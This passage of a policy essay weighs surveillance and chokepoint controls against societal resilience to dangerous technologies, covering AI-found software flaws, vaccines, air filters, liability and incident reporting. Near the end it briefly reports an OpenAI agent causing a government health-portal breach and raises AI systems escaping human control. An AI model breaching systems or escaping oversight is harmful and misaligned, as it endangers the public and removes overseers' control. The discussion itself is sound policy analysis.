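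A system that watches everyone could also cause a catastrophe. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that states have committed the atrocities that come closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. A tyrannical world government would have no foreign rivals to stop it, and its victims would have nowhere to flee. Surveillance that cut the chance of a technological disaster by one percentage point but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by two would be a mistake, even for someone who cared only about preventing catastrophes.

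Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, argue that emergency powers are traditionally a response to a direct and looming threat, whereas a risk can be distant and uncertain. If a risk is enough to justify such powers, it is hard to say when the emergency ends. They also ask who would decide what "humanity" needs, and fear that it would be a "global security elite" within the existing international hierarchy.

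Bostrom accepts that building the system would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", even if its builders never meant to use it that way. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use, and showing officials only the information they need. But he doubts that governments can safely wait for proof of danger, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days before an attack. The historical record, with many abusive states and no easy nukes, supports the critics less than it seems to, because people in a vulnerable world would see the same record until somebody made the fatal discovery.

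Milder controls can become intrusive too. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, imagines that bomb-makers needed less and less uranium. At first inspectors would only have to watch large stocks, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner thinks AI resembles this case because a given ability keeps getting cheaper to achieve.

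### The case for resilience

Nielsen observes that the danger of a technology depends on more than the laws of physics. Whether a virus causes a pandemic, for example, depends partly on people's immune systems. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under semi-anarchic conditions. If the danger depends on circumstances such as immunity, governments may be able to reduce it by changing those circumstances.

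The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan defend this approach in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal processes of government. They argue that the more of these features an intervention has, the better the justification it needs.

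Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such interventions are expensive, as nuclear non-proliferation has been, and tend to grow. AI has no bottleneck as hard to bypass as enriched uranium, so they expect governments to move on to restricting open-weight models and access to hosted ones. The process would then start again with the next powerful technology. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, sent a month after the essay appeared, suggests their concern about unilateral action was reasonable.

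They do not reject every control. They regard chip export controls as modest and accept that testing models before release could give defenders time. But they think restrictions can delay the spread of an AI capability by a few months at most, and that a system with a single chokepoint could fail after one breakthrough that makes training cheaper. They would therefore put most effort into resilience, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. The report calls current efforts uneven and largely untested.

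For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. Both are controls at chokepoints, so part of the disagreement is about which chokepoints to control. Licensing an AI model restricts a tool with many uses, whereas DNA screening applies to a step much closer to making a weapon.

Resilience also requires more of government than a ban does. Congress would have to fund it, agencies would have to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies would have to improve their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government is not known for its competence at this kind of work.

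### Patching software

Resilience should be easiest to build in software, because developers can fix a flaw once they know about it. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that test software with huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long found far more flaws than humans could. Anyone can download them, but defenders have benefited more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

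Claude Mythos Preview has provided a much harder test. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. The bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. The newsletter Resilient Cyber relayed that developers had patched only 75 (14 per cent) of the 530 serious flaws the project had disclosed. Patches took two weeks on average, not counting flaws that were still unpatched. Later counts were higher but inconsistent. The security company VulnCheck found 421 patched flaws listed on Anthropic's dashboard but 202 in its detailed ledger.

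A patch also protects nobody until people install it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were already known to be exploiting. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been disclosed in 2026 by November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to help with patching. Outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration suggested that the rush to patch was itself breaking things. This fits Manheim's concern in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that some kinds of complexity make a society fragile even without an attacker.

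The number of flaws found overstates the immediate danger, because attackers use only some of them. In July CyberScoop reported an analysis that found no sign that attackers were more likely to exploit flaws discovered by AI than other flaws. AI had played little part in finding the flaws attackers used in the first half of the year, but the most powerful tools for finding flaws had arrived only in April and May.

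### Vaccines, filters and early warning

Biological defences take longer than software patches. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers at almost no cost, but a vaccine needs human trials, factories and someone to give each injection. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but the recorded death toll had already reached about 1.5 million. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

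Air filters work even when no one knows which pathogen is coming. In early 2021, researchers at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge detected the Covid virus in the air of a Covid ward before they switched on portable filters. They found none while the filters ran, then detected it again after switching them off. The test did not measure how many infections the filters prevented. Filters also have to be in place when the pathogen arrives, and most buildings don't have them.

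Monitoring disease is far less intrusive than monitoring people. Researchers in San Diego detected new Covid variants in sewage up to 14 days before they showed up in tests on patients. If infections double every three and a half days, there will be one sixteenth as many when a response begins 14 days earlier. But early warning only helps if a government has a response ready, such as masks, filters or vaccine factories that can switch products quickly.

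### Liability, insurance, norms and incident reports

Governments can also influence people without controlling any input, but other people then have to know something about the person who might cause harm:

| Tool | What others need to know about the actor | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Who caused the harm and whether they can pay | People who are anonymous, poor or willing to die |
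| Insurance | Who they are, how they work and how often such work goes wrong | Anyone who can operate without cover |
| Professional norms | Whether they care what their colleagues think | Outsiders and determined dissenters |
| Incident reporting | Who runs the system and whether they will notice and admit a failure | Attackers and secretive companies |

Liability encourages caution only up to the amount a company can lose. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer can expect to pay only $10 million of it, so liability gives it one hundredth of the incentive it should have. Nielsen suggests a tax on the dangers that AI companies create, perhaps including harms from their open-weight models. A tax could take effect before a disaster and would not depend on the company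 surviving one, but officials would have to estimate the danger.

Insurers have a reason to check what their customers do. American law requires operators of large nuclear reactors to carry insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared pool of more than $15 billion. It also limits their liability beyond that. This system depends on licensing, which lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission identify every operator and require insurance. Insurers would also struggle to price coverage for an AI catastrophe because they have no past losses from which to estimate how often one would occur.

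Norms can influence people before they do anything illegal, as at Asilomar. They are weakest when one person can act alone. If 100 scientists each have an independent 1 per cent chance of publishing a dangerous method, the chance that at least one publishes is 63 per cent. With 300 scientists, it is 95 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues describe a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the person who most underestimates the danger may decide for everyone, even when everyone has good intentions.

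Incident reports help authorities learn from failures, but only if the operator recognises a failure and the law covers it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that limits on the EU's reporting duty could leave serious incidents unreported. One of its examples is a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026. According to Information Age, an OpenAI agent was responsible, and the Australian government did not hear about the breach until September. Reports that arrive three months late still help authorities write better rules, but they come too late to help stop the incident.

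### How much time does a defence need?

Many supporters of chokepoints, like Sastry and colleagues, value even leaky controls because they give people time to build defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly treats adaptation as a complement to controls, which become less practical as more developers can build advanced AI. Toner calls the period between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She opposes indefinite non-proliferation but supports limited restrictions that lengthen this period, and better forecasts that let defenders start sooner.

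The value of a delay depends on how long the defence takes:

**Exposed time = time the defence needs − time before attackers get the ability**

If the result is negative, the defence is ready first. The examples below use the two measured defence times and assume defenders start work when the ability first appears. A 210-day delay is roughly the seven-month lag of open-weight models.

| Defence | Time needed | Exposed time with no delay | With a 30-day delay | With a 210-day delay |
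|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software patch at the median speed | 87 days | 87 days | 57 days | None |
| A new vaccine at Covid-19 speed | 326 days | 326 days | 296 days | 116 days |

A 210-day delay would be long enough for the median patch, but some patches would take longer. If organisations kept patching at a steady rate, with the number of open flaws halving every 87 days, about 79 per cent would still be open after 30 days and 19 per cent after 210. An attacker who needed only one open flaw could still get in, though there would be far fewer victims to choose from.

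The vaccine figures are optimistic because nobody can start designing a vaccine against a specific pathogen until they know which one to expect. If an AI model gains a dangerous ability in biology, defenders can use the delay before others get it to install filters, stockpile masks and prepare factories. But the 326 days for the vaccine may begin only after an attack. In biology, the argument from delay therefore applies mainly to defences that protect against many pathogens at once.

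A delay that ends before the defence is ready can still save lives if the harm builds up gradually, as it would with a long series of cyberattacks, because each day of delay prevents a day of damage. If one attack could do most of the harm at once, such a delay may only postpone the disaster.

Restricting access to a model gives defenders no head start over attackers if it shuts out both, so *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends giving defenders access first. It predicts that leading companies will adopt such tools largely on their own, but that less prepared operators of critical services will need help. Without that help, these operators will remain almost as exposed as before, even if attackers' access is delayed for longer.

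New abilities may also arrive faster than defenders can respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important new abilities with the time defenders need to respond adequately. If a new ability appears every 60 days and defenders take 87 days to deal with each, one at a time, they fall another 27 days behind with every ability. This does not prove that the danger is growing, because existing defences may already cover some of the new abilities. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), releasing the same model may be acceptable in a society with strong defences and too dangerous in one without them.

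Toner warns that even a well-used buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a way to make already public models much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to people who misuse AI. She is much less confident that societies could adapt in time to AI systems that escape human control, because they have no experience with machines more capable than humans.
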